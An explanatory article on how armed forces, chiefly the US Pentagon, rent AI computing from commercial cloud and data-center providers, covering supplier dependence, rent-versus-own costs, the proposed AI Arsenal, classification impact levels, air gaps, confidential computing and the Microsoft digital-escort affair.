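# Military use of commercially owned AI data centers and the risk of depending on one provider

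## What it means for a military to be a tenant in an AI data center

A data center is a building full of computers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) have halls of accelerators, the chips, usually graphics processors, that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Armed forces and intelligence agencies increasingly rent time on accelerators owned by private companies, often the same ones that supply AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A tenant is a customer whose work runs on computing, or in a building, that someone else owns.

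The landlord is usually a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over a network. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Oracle hold the main cloud contracts of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. *Cloud Conundrum* (Giannetti, 2021), an essay for an Air Force journal, traces the idea of cloud computing to the mainframes of the 1950s and 1960s, which many users shared, and summarizes the official US definition of a cloud as using someone else's computer for a fee.

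A military tenant in an AI data center now depends on several companies at once, so it has to know who they are, which of them could interrupt its work, and how long it would take to recover.

### The layers of an AI service

An AI service depends on six layers: land, power, the building, the accelerators and the network that connects them, the cloud software that divides the machines among customers, and the AI model. One company can own all six, but ownership at OpenAI's flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, is almost as divided as it can be.

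The developer Crusoe holds the 900-acre site there on a ground lease from another developer, Lancium, according to the property news outlet Bisnow. Lancium also provides the power infrastructure but has no further role, its chief executive told Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. The electricity comes mainly from the regional grid, with a 350-megawatt gas plant on site as backup. Crusoe constructs the buildings and owns them with the investment firm Blue Owl. Oracle leases the site for 15 years, buys the Nvidia chips and leases the computing to OpenAI, according to a press report that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes. OpenAI supplies the model. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a research group's running estimate, put the campus at 824 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026, equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 accelerators,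 at a capital cost of $31.2 billion.

### One request, followed down

Abilene is a commercial campus, but a military request passes through the same kinds of layers. Suppose an intelligence analyst on a military command's staff wants a summary of last night's ship movements near a port. The Pentagon does not publish how it routes such requests, so this example combines arrangements that companies and reporters have described.

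1. The analyst types the question into an application, which sits on top of the six layers. A likely one is the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the military uses for targeting. Taxpayers paid for its development, but the data analytics company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military, as Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, point out. Palantir could stop the request by withdrawing the license or by shipping a faulty update. The military could stop it too, by closing the analyst's account.
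2. The application hands the question to a model, in this case one of OpenAI's. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company set out terms under which it runs and updates the safety filters around the model itself, so it could block this one question. It could also end the contract if the government broke the terms. The agreement left out Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new one; hence an analyst at a command.
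3. Cloud software checks the user's credentials, finds a free machine and moves the data. OpenAI sells to defense agencies through AWS, for classified work as well as unclassified, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (2026). AWS could suspend the account, as it did to the social network Parler in January 2021.
4. The accelerators do the arithmetic. Their owner (Amazon on this path, Oracle in Abilene) could assign them to another customer, or have too few to go round.
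5. The operator of the building could shut a hall. So could a broken chiller.
6. The electric utility, or whoever runs an on-site plant, could cut the power. Batteries and backup generators buy time.
7. The landowner could end a ground lease, though that is a matter of courts and years. On a base such as Fort Bliss in Texas, the landowner is the Army itself.

Suppliers differ in how selectively they can cut off service. OpenAI or AWS can refuse a single query or customer within seconds without affecting others, while a utility can only cut power to the whole site, including its commercial tenants. A supplier that wants to put pressure on a military, or keep its product out of a particular operation, will therefore act near the top of the stack, whereas disruptions from storms and equipment faults mostly begin near the bottom. Contracts limit when a company may cut off service but do not remove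 its technical ability to do so.

### Training, running and booking the machines

Answering the analyst's question means running a model, which the industry calls inference. Before that, a developer trains the model by feeding it huge amounts of text or other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the output is good. Training ties up thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Developers save their progress, so an interruption usually loses them time and money but not the model. Inference takes far less computing per request, but the machines have to be available when the analyst submits the question.

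A trained model's weights are a file, and the developer can install a copy elsewhere. A military can therefore run a model inside a classified facility even though it was trained on commercial machines. If the training site burned down, the classified copy would keep working, but the next version would be delayed. AI laboratories often use the same fleet of chips to train models and to run them. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it was using over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve its Claude models.

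Tenants pay for accelerators in two ways. On-demand capacity is whatever happens to be free, at a price per use, and there may be none available. Reserved capacity is computing that the provider sets aside for one customer under contract, whether or not the customer uses it. One AWS reservation product lets the customer book a number of machines for a future date, which suits a short training job. For work that must not be turned away, AWS's *On-Demand Capacity Reservations and Capacity Blocks for ML* recommends a different kind of reservation, which holds the capacity for as long as the customer needs it.

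The large AI laboratories reserve computing on a much larger scale. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's technology, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. But even a huge reservation can end early if the contract has an exit clause. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, rents computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's stock-market filing reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

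The location of the machines also matters. A region is a group of a cloud provider's data centers in one area, run as a unit. Each AWS region has at least three "availability zones", which are data centers or clusters of them with their own power and cooling. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones are up to 60 miles apart, far enough that one fire or flood should not take out two. AWS does not automatically copy a customer's resources from one region to another, so customers must protect themselves against losing a whole region. Secret work also has few regions it can be copied to. An Amazon timeline that runs to 2025 lists two regions for unclassified government work, two for Secret and two for Top Secret, so a Top Secret mission that loses one region has only one other Amazon region left.

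### Four degrees of sharing

People who worry about the military and chatbots "sharing a data center" may mean that both use the same company, campus, building or machine.

The military and commercial AI developers now commonly rely on the same company. Amazon trains and serves Claude for Anthropic, runs the Secret and Top Secret regions, and announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new computing for government customers. Anthropic's ceiling of 5 gigawatts is almost four times that capacity. Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses in Abilene, and on May 1, 2026, it announced an agreement to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks (Oracle, 2026). Oracle was one of eight companies in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, along with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX.

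SpaceX is the most unusual case because it supplies AI to the Pentagon while drawing a large income from Anthropic, a laboratory the Pentagon had banned. Five days after the Pentagon's announcement, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) described an agreement giving Anthropic access to Colossus 1, a cluster of over 220,000 Nvidia processors. By then, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products out of national security systems. A federal judge ruled the designation illegal in August.

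The tenants in these deals share a provider's management, finances, supply of new chips and often its administrative software, although none of the deals puts a classified program and a commercial chatbot on the same computer. A bankruptcy or a boardroom decision at the provider therefore affects all of them, wherever their machines are.

Companies that share a campus also share some physical risks. Microsoft is building two data centers in Abilene beside the eight for OpenAI and Oracle (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*). Microsoft's buildings will have their own 900-megawatt power plant, so one plant failure need not stop both neighbors, but a tornado or a missile might. Military sites can have neighbors too. When Microsoft planned its first data centers for the Pentagon alone, it placed them near its existing government facilities in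 Iowa and Virginia but isolated from them, according to FedScoop's *Microsoft slates new cloud centers dedicated to Defense Department*.

Tenants of one building also share its cooling, electrical equipment, guards and perhaps repair crews. Giannetti recounts how lightning in Texas disrupted the air conditioning at a Microsoft data center in September 2018. The equipment shut itself down as the halls heated up, and normal service took 21 hours to return.

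On a shared machine, only software separates two tenants, and a flaw in it could let one read the other's data or slow its work. Tenants can pay to avoid this risk, but they also give up some features. According to the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) in Azure Government*, the company offered two regions exclusively to the Pentagon and three that the Pentagon shared with other federal, state and local agencies. In the shared regions, some services needed extra configuration to meet isolation rules for sensitive unclassified data. Microsoft nonetheless steered new military work toward the shared regions because they had about 150 approved services, compared with 60 in the exclusive ones.

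A military mission can have machines, a building and even a cloud region to itself and still share the provider with other customers. Exclusive hardware protects well against spying by other tenants, but not against the provider withdrawing its service. Adding a second provider on the same campus does not protect the mission from a tornado that hits the campus.

### How long would the mission be down?

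A mission has single-provider dependence when losing one supplier would stop it because no substitute could take over in time. The test is to compare how long the mission would be down if the supplier vanished today with the longest outage it could tolerate. That limit might be a week for a payroll office and less than a minute for an air-defense center. If the mission would be down for longer than its limit, it is dependent on that supplier, even if the contract lists several others.

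A supplier that has vanished is a more serious problem than one that has failed, because it can't repair its own system. The Texas shutdown lasted less than a day, and when a mistyped command took down Amazon's storage service on the East Coast in February 2017, the company restored it in five hours. If the supplier is gone, the customer has to rebuild elsewhere, and the length of the outage depends on lock-in, which is the cost and delay of moving work from one supplier to another.

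The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the US Navy's ships, has estimated that delay. Its 2025 *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions* explains why it wanted to order cloud services from Microsoft without competition. NAVSEA had built its platform with Microsoft's own tools for storing data, managing encryption keys and passing files between classification levels. Moving the platform to another provider would "delay NAVSEA at least 36 months" and affect all 15 organizations that use it, for work that includes fleet readiness analysis, weapons testing and wargaming. Amazon, Google and Oracle each confirmed that they could not take over the full platform as it stood in the time available.

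The estimate may be too high, because it was used to justify skipping a competition and a long delay helped the case. It also assumes an orderly move, with the old system running alongside the new one. After a sudden loss, the lack of an old system to copy from would slow recovery, but commanders could speed it up by rebuilding the most urgent functions first and hurrying the security approvals. Even if recovery took a third of the estimated time, readiness analysis would be down for a year.

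A second contract does not by itself end a military's dependence on one provider. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) pays both Microsoft and Amazon for cloud services, but by its own account Amazon could not replace Microsoft. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which hears protests over federal contracts, let stand NAVSEA's $65 million order to Microsoft and its $76 million order to Amazon, both placed without competition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2’s Protests* (2026).

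The outage can be much shorter at the model layer. Since August 31, 2026, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, has offered OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Someone who lost access to one while drafting a memo could open another within minutes. Models inside larger systems are harder to replace. In October, eight months after the ban, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude.

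The test also has to cover suppliers that sit between the mission and the cloud. The Air Force's Cloud One platform uses cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the contractor Leidos has run it since 2025. One of its applications combines air-defense radar data from across North America. Hackers got into Cloud One, and the discovery disrupted work across the platform, according to people interviewed for *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026). The Air Force would not comment, and the reporters could not establish how far the intruders got. The disruption spread through the platform that the applications shared, even though four cloud companies supplied the services beneath it.

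## Why armed forces rent computing, and what they still own

Armed forces accept this dependence because renting usually gets them more machines, and sooner, than they could buy or build themselves. The leading AI models also run mostly on computers that their developers or the developers' partners control. For work that runs day and night, though, owning is often cheaper. The US government already owns some very large computers, and in April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $29.5 billion to start a fleet of AI data centers.

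### Money and time

Private companies spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and the leading laboratories raised over $120 billion, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). He gave a House subcommittee these figures to explain why his office should use private investment for defense rather than try to outspend it. By comparison, the Pentagon requested $413.1 billion in fiscal 2027 for equipment of every kind, from submarines to ammunition (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 Defense Budget*, 2026).

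The Pentagon, however, only has to pay for the machines it needs, not match a whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus cost $31.2 billion, less than 8% of that equipment request. The US military could buy such a campus if it gave up something else, but most other armed forces could not.

Speed is a better argument for renting. Stanley put the usual wait for new government infrastructure at three to five years and said industry has computing "already available today". Private developers can also build fast. xAI says it had the first stage of Colossus 1 running 122 days after it started work in 2024, helped by moving into an existing factory.

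Building data centers quickly can bring legal trouble. Opponents of AI data centers in Mississippi have sued, arguing that the sites operate illegally and pollute the surrounding area. The Justice Department responded that national security requires the sites, according to *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026). Epic Fury is the US military operation against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. The government was therefore defending privately owned buildings as part of the country's military strength.

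Renting is faster than building only if the provider has spare machines or will have some soon. Otherwise the military waits for construction like any other customer, and it may then need extra months to get the site approved for classified work.

### Chips that age

Nvidia introduced new generations of data center accelerators in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Older chips keep working, but newer ones do more computing with the same electricity, so an owner who keeps the old ones falls behind owners who upgrade. In 2025 Amazon cut the working life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

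An armed force that rents computing can move to newer chips when its contract ends. If it owns its machines, it has to request money to replace them, and budget officials start work on a request long before the money arrives. This makes renting attractive for experiments and for training large models, where the newest chips matter most.

Armed forces that rent computing still pay for ageing hardware, because the provider includes that cost in the rent. A long lease on particular machines also leaves the tenant paying for old chips it can't return. Plenty of military work doesn't need the newest hardware. For example, a modest model that picks out vehicles in drone footage can run for years on the chips it started with.

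### The models come with the computing

In its AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its digital office to arrange for the latest models to reach the force within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon is to treat the ability to meet this deadline as "a primary procurement criterion" for models.

Thirty days is very little time to install a new model on government machines, test it and approve it at several classification levels. A cloud provider that runs the model for commercial customers has already done much of the engineering. Some developers also own the cloud. Google, for example, supplies both Gemini and the machines it runs on.

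Armed forces rent computing partly because of what developers will agree to. Developers could install a model's weights in a government data center, but the weights are their most valuable property, and they prefer to keep them where they or a partner have control. Claude was the first model with closely held weights on classified military networks, as Toh and Mullins note, and it got there through commercial partners. Even if the Pentagon owned the chips, it would still need a license for the model. Models with published weights avoid that problem, because anyone with suitable machines can run them.

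### When owning becomes cheaper

A tenant who rents by the hour pays only for the hours it uses, while an owner pays for the whole year. Owning therefore becomes cheaper once a machine is busy enough. The break-even point is:

**break-even use rate = yearly cost of owning one accelerator ÷ (8,760 hours × hourly rent)**

A year has 8,760 hours. The yearly cost of owning should include power, repairs, staff, and a share of the purchase price and the building.

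Suppose, for illustration, that owning an accelerator costs $14,000 a year and renting a similar one costs $3 an hour. Renting nonstop for a year would cost $26,280. Owning costs about 53% of that, so it is cheaper if the military keeps the machine busy more than about 53% of the time.

A chatbot for office staff might be busy ten hours a day, five days a week, or about 30% of the time, so the military should rent the computing for it. A system that searches satellite images is busy nearly all the time, and owning the hardware would save almost half the cost of renting it.

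The break-even rate rises to 80% if the rent is $2 an hour and falls to 32% if it is $5. Below about $1.60 an hour, renting is cheaper even for a machine that runs constantly.

Epoch AI's figures for Abilene give a rough estimate of the cost of owning. The capital cost is $31.2 billion for the equivalent of a million H100s, or about $31,000 each. Spread over five years, with about $700 a year added for electricity, that is roughly $7,000 a year. At the same rent of $3 an hour, owning is cheaper than renting if the chips are in use more than about 27% of the time. If the chips need replacing after three years, the yearly cost rises to about $11,000 and the break-even rate to 42%.

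This estimate is for one of the largest AI sites in the world, and it leaves out staff, repairs and interest. A military buying a few thousand chips would pay more per chip and need a more heavily protected building. If these extra costs doubled the total, the break-even rate would be back at about 53%.

### Why average use misleads

Military demand can jump within days. Stanley testified that during the operation against Iran, the Pentagon had four times as many users and its daily AI data consumption rose eightfold. The computing needed may not have risen as sharply as data consumption.

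Take a command that keeps 1,000 accelerators busy in peacetime and needs 8,000 during a three-month war. Using the same illustrative prices, it has several ways to get them:

| Plan | Year of peace | Year with a three-month war |
|---|---|---|
| Own 8,000 | $112 million | $112 million |
| Rent by the hour as needed | $26 million | $72 million |
| Own 1,000 and rent the rest by the hour | $14 million | $60 million |
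| Reserve 8,000 all year at $3 an hour | $210 million | $210 million |

A planner has to apply the break-even test to each block of machines separately, not to the fleet's average use. In the war year, a fleet of 8,000 machines would be busy 34% of the time on average, which is below the 53% break-even point. Renting all of them would cost $72 million, but 1,000 are busy all year, and owning those would cut the bill to $60 million.

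The cheapest plan also assumes that 7,000 accelerators will be available at the usual price in the week a war begins, but other customers may already be using them. A command that wants to be sure of having them has to reserve them and pay for them through years of peace. At $3 an hour, that costs nearly twice as much as owning them, so the provider would have to cut its price by almost half to match the cost of owning. What the military can legally claim in a crisis without a reservation is a separate question.

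The formula also omits the loss from not having a machine when one is needed. For an air-defense center with missiles on the way, that loss is far greater than $3 an hour.

War can also use up the funds that pay for rented computing. The Pentagon buys most of its command software with operations and maintenance funds, which also cover training and repairs, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). Adam Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military, so he has an interest in more funding for it, but the strain he describes is real. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated the extra cost of the Iran war at $34 billion to $42 billion. The Navy cut exercises and flying hours. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, none of it dedicated to AI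 software.

Rented computing is usually an operating expense, so a military that rents by the hour could see its bill multiply in the same months that its operating budget runs short. A military that owns its machines would already have paid for them.

### What the January 2026 strategy says about computing

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January memorandum is mostly about adopting AI faster, with one paragraph on computing. Under that paragraph, the Pentagon will "invest substantial resources" in expanding its access to AI computing, from data centers to equipment in the field. It will partner with companies to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment. It will also work with other agencies on technical standards for secure data centers and use the computing platform that the Energy Department is developing under the Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in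 science.

The paragraph does not specify whether access means renting, owning or sharing. The unclassified memorandum sets no budget for computing and no limit on how far a mission may depend on one company. It does require program managers to buy modular AI systems with enough documentation for another company to connect to them without the main contractor's help, which could make a supplier easier to replace.

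Hegseth has said that the department will also pursue its own computing on military installations, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Some of the computing on bases may belong to companies that lease the land rather than to the military.

To speed up the work, the strategy relied partly on money from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 budget law that gave the Pentagon funds outside its regular appropriations.

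### The supercomputers the government already owns

The US government has owned large computers since the 1940s, when the Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. The government's best-known machine today is El Capitan, at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Scientists use it to simulate nuclear weapons so that the country can maintain them without test explosions. It took first place in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers in November 2024. It has about 44,000 AMD accelerators, draws roughly 30 megawatts and cost around $600 million.

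That is small compared with the largest commercial AI sites. Colossus 1 has about five times as many accelerators, and Abilene's computing equipment draws about 27 times as much power. Chips differ, so these ratios only roughly indicate the gap in useful computing.

The Pentagon's own supercomputers are smaller still. Its High Performance Computing Modernization Program has centers in Ohio, Maryland, Mississippi and Hawaii, where researchers and engineers forecast weather and test designs for ships and aircraft. Narwhal, which the Navy installed in Mississippi in 2021, has a peak speed of 12.8 petaflops, or 12.8 million billion calculations a second. El Capitan scored more than a hundred times that when it was first ranked.

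Owning these supercomputers makes financial sense because scientists submit jobs to a queue and wait their turn, so the machines can work through the night and their use stays far above the break-even rate. A queue is much less suitable for an analyst who needs an answer during an operation. Supercomputers can train and run AI models, but the existing ones could not replace a cloud service with hundreds of thousands of users. GenAI.mil alone had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026.

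The government owns the Livermore laboratory, but a contractor runs it. If that contractor left, the government would still have the building, the computer and the data, though it would need skilled people to keep them working.

### The AI Arsenal

The Pentagon's plan to own much more AI computing is called the AI Arsenal. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) include $29.5 billion for it. The money would pay for several data centers and their first accelerators and AI supercomputers. The buildings would be hardened against attack and approved as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, the secure spaces where the government handles its most closely held intelligence.

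Stanley described three sizes of installation:

- **National centers**, of 100 megawatts or more, would train the largest models on classified data. They would stand beside power plants that the armed services plan to build on their bases.
- **Regional centers**, of 10 megawatts or more, would adapt models for particular commands, for example to recognize the equipment of forces in the Pacific or to understand local dialects in intercepted conversations.
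- **Modular units**, of up to 1 megawatt, would travel by truck, rail or ship and analyze drone footage and signals even when cut off from every network.

At Abilene's prices, $29.5 billion would buy nearly 800 megawatts of computing equipment, almost as much as Abilene itself. The Pentagon would probably get less, because it wants several sites, hardened buildings and protection against eavesdropping.

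The Pentagon's reason for the plan is that its offices buy small clusters of graphics processors separately, which the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". If the offices pooled their demand, they could use each other's idle machines, and a single large order should bring a better price. But the Pentagon could gain both advantages by renting as one customer. Control is a stronger reason to own the machines, because no provider could give them to someone else or end the service over a dispute.

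The extent of that control depends on who would own and run the halls, and the Pentagon has described this in different ways. In DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, an official called the project "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure". The mandatory budget overview lists a larger item, $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", which combines government-owned computing with some facilities that contractors would own and operate. The $29.5 billion is probably the equipment-buying part of that sum, since both figures fall under the same budget heading, but neither document states the connection.

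Stanley's testimony also points to a mix of government-owned and rented computing. He said that while the government builds the national centers, it is working with industry to use existing capacity. The plan would therefore begin with rented or shared machines, and some contractor-owned ones could remain after the national centers open. Even those centers would need chips from a company such as Nvidia, and probably contractors for maintenance.

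Replacing ageing accelerators is a weak point in the plan. The budget line that contains the AI Arsenal has less than $1.2 billion in regular funds planned for all its programs from fiscal 2028 through 2031. Other accounts could pay for electricity and staff, and Congress could add money later. If it didn't, the Pentagon would own ageing accelerators in the early 2030s while commercial tenants moved on to newer ones.

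### What Congress has done with the request

All of the $29.5 billion was to come from mandatory funding, outside the regular defense appropriations bill. The administration wanted Congress to pass it as part of a $350 billion defense package through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority.

Senate appropriators, who write the regular spending bills, were already casting doubt on the package in June (Novelly, 2026, *'A terrible risk'*). After the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) judged that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option. President Trump renewed his call for the full sum on November 12, and Hegseth lobbied for it that week, but it wasn't clear that enough Republicans would vote for it (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350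 Billion Defense Package*).

Senate appropriators have preserved part of the package in their fiscal 2027 bill, which moves nearly $69 billion of the requested mandatory money into regular funds, according to the Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The bill provides $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense program and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. If all of that comes out of the $69 billion, about $13 billion is left for everything else, less than half of what the AI Arsenal would need.

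The Senate Appropriations Committee objected to the method of funding in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It argued that progress depends on steady yearly increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve it. That reasoning applies particularly well to accelerators, because their owner has to keep replacing them.

Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, has said that the $350 billion bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He added that any reconciliation bill, if one was still possible, would have to be smaller and deal with the defense budget shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran. The AI Arsenal would then have to compete with those war costs for funding.

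## How secret and commercial work are kept apart

Much of the Pentagon's classified AI work is likely to stay on machines that cloud providers own, because Congress may not pay for the AI Arsenal. Providers have four main ways to keep that work apart from their commercial business. Stronger methods make it harder to lend machines from one side to the other.

### From shared machines to air-gapped regions

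The weakest method relies on software. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual machines and gives each tenant its own, so a flaw in the hypervisor can expose one tenant's data to another. In its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes the security rules for the Pentagon's cloud suppliers, also warns that police seizing a commercial customer's data could take military data stored on the same drives.

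Dedicated machines aren't shared with other customers, so an attacker can't rent space on the same computer and try to break through the hypervisor. But the machines still use the provider's network and management software, so a dishonest administrator or a hacker with an administrator's password could reach them.

A dedicated room or building adds physical protection. DISA treats equipment in a commercial data center as if it were on a military base if it meets certain conditions. The equipment must be in its own room or cage, or at least in locked cabinets with sides that can't be removed. An electronic system must check and log everyone who enters. The computers that manage the equipment must also be dedicated to it, which blocks the administrator's usual route of access.

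The strongest method is an air-gapped region, which has no network connection to the public internet or to less protected systems. Staff with security clearances run it, and it has its own copy of the provider's cloud software. Users of a Secret region connect through the Pentagon's separate Secret network, SIPRNet.

Secret networks are rarely cut off completely. Analysts need commercial satellite images and the machines need software updates, so guarded transfer systems inspect incoming files and let approved ones through. Anything that enters this way can carry an attack. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, probably reached their isolated control systems on USB drives.

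### The Pentagon's impact levels

An impact level is the Pentagon's grade for how sensitive the data is that a cloud service may hold. The levels in use are 2, 4, 5 and 6. DISA's January 2025 guide set these minimum requirements:

| Level | Data | Who may share the machines | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and low-risk unclassified data | Anyone | Software |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified data, including some that directly supports operations | Government bodies and their contractors; sometimes other companies | Strong software separation, with monitoring for break-ins |
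| 5 | Unclassified data that needs more protection, including national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors working for them | Physical separation from tenants outside the federal government |
| 6 | Data up to Secret | Federal agencies and contractors with Secret work | Dedicated equipment in a facility approved for classified work |

At level 5, servers, storage and networks must be physically separate, but the room need not be, so a level 5 server could stand in the same hall as one that runs a commercial chatbot. The guide's wording on this level is loose. One passage accepts software separation from non-military clouds in general, and DISA noted that it was revising the section.

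Even at level 6, software is enough to separate one Secret mission from another. DISA expects a Secret cloud to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one, but the provider may sell it only under a federal contract. The guide does not cover Top Secret work, which follows other rules.

The levels grade the harm that a leak or tampering would cause. Availability is mostly left to the contract, and DISA can approve a service with a poor availability rating. A level 6 approval therefore isn't evidence that the service will stay up for as long as a mission needs it.

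### Which AI services have approval

A cloud service first needs a provisional authorization from DISA at a particular level, and then an official responsible for the mission must accept the remaining risk. DISA authorizes individual services rather than whole companies. An AI application that runs on another company's cloud may lose its authorization if that cloud loses its own, which is another way one supplier could stop a mission.

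There appears to be no public list of the AI models approved for Secret and Top Secret work. The agreements that eight companies reached with the Pentagon in May 2026 cover deployment on classified networks, but they don't show which products have passed both steps.

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said on September 10 that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved from Anthropic's models to others. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also said users of the Maven targeting platform now had versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Michael did not specify the classification levels.

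Approval takes time even for unclassified work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal after months of security testing. Hegseth's target for new models is 30 days.

The approved version can also do less than the commercial one. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let the official build automated agents or connect the models to an email inbox.

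### What encryption hides from the owner

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Data needs this protection in storage, while moving between machines and while a processor is working on it.

DISA requires that missions be able to encrypt stored data with keys that only the military controls, so someone who steals a drive can't read it. The military can also make its data unreadable without the provider's help by deleting the key, which matters when it leaves a provider on bad terms. Some ready-made applications can't work this way because the provider's software has to read the data. Missions may still use them after a risk analysis.

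Encryption in transit protects data on the cables between a military network and the cloud. The provider can still see how much traffic arrives, when, and at which machines. A sudden rise in traffic from one military command could suggest that an operation is near, even if nobody can read the data.

Encryption in use is newer and much harder. An ordinary accelerator holds the user's question, the answer and the model's weights in readable form while it works. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep them hidden from the machine's owner. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, it works roughly like this:

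1. The processor and the accelerator start in a protected state.
2. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This step is called attestation.
3. The tenant checks the signature and compares the measurement with the software it expected.
4. If they match, the tenant sends its data, which stays encrypted in memory and on the links between chips.

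*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encryption that protects prompts, answers and model weights throughout. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the previous generation's H100 did not encrypt the accelerator's own memory or the direct links between accelerators. A military that rents older machines would therefore get weaker protection.

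Even on new machines, the tenant has to trust both the provider and Nvidia. Most confidential computing hardware is not built to resist physical tampering, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, so the provider still has to guard the building. Nvidia has published too little about its design for outsiders to evaluate it properly, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

The owner can still see how many machines a tenant uses, for how long, and how much power they draw. It can replace the software on a machine, although attestation should reveal the change if the tenant checks. It can also switch the machine off, which encryption can't prevent.

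### What stays shared behind an air gap

An air gap cuts the network connection, but a classified region still has a lot in common with the provider's commercial business.

A classified room in a commercial building shares power and cooling with the rest of the building, and even a separate building may use the same electric grid.

Cleared employees run the secret cloud region, but most of the people who wrote its software work on the commercial cloud and may have no clearance. The cleared team needs their advice when a fault is too difficult for it to fix alone. Cleaners and repair workers can enter a Secret facility without the usual background check if someone escorts them.

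Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip or controls a power supply. The classified and commercial sides usually buy the same equipment, so they get the same firmware, with the same flaws.

Replacement accelerators for the classified region come from the same factories as those for commercial halls, and often through the same warehouses. In a shortage, the region competes with commercial halls for them. Someone who tampered with parts before delivery could get them past the air gap without using a network.

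Staff can test a software update before moving it to the secret systems, which gives them a chance to catch a fault that has already hit commercial customers. But the delay leaves known security holes open longer.

An air gap therefore protects well against someone trying to log in from outside, but much less against a flaw or malicious change in a product that both the secret and commercial systems use.

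### The digital escort affair

In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held data at impact levels 4 and 5, just below classified.

Pentagon rules required people who handled such data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but much of Microsoft's engineering staff was abroad. The company's solution was to have Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, enter commands for the foreign engineers:

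1. An engineer in China responded to a request for technical support.
2. An escort in the United States took the case, and the two met on a video call.
3. The engineer briefly described the job, such as installing an update, and sent the commands.
4. The escort pasted the commands into the Pentagon's cloud.

The last step was weak because many escorts couldn't tell what the commands did. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." A contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement and technical skills only preferred. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China.

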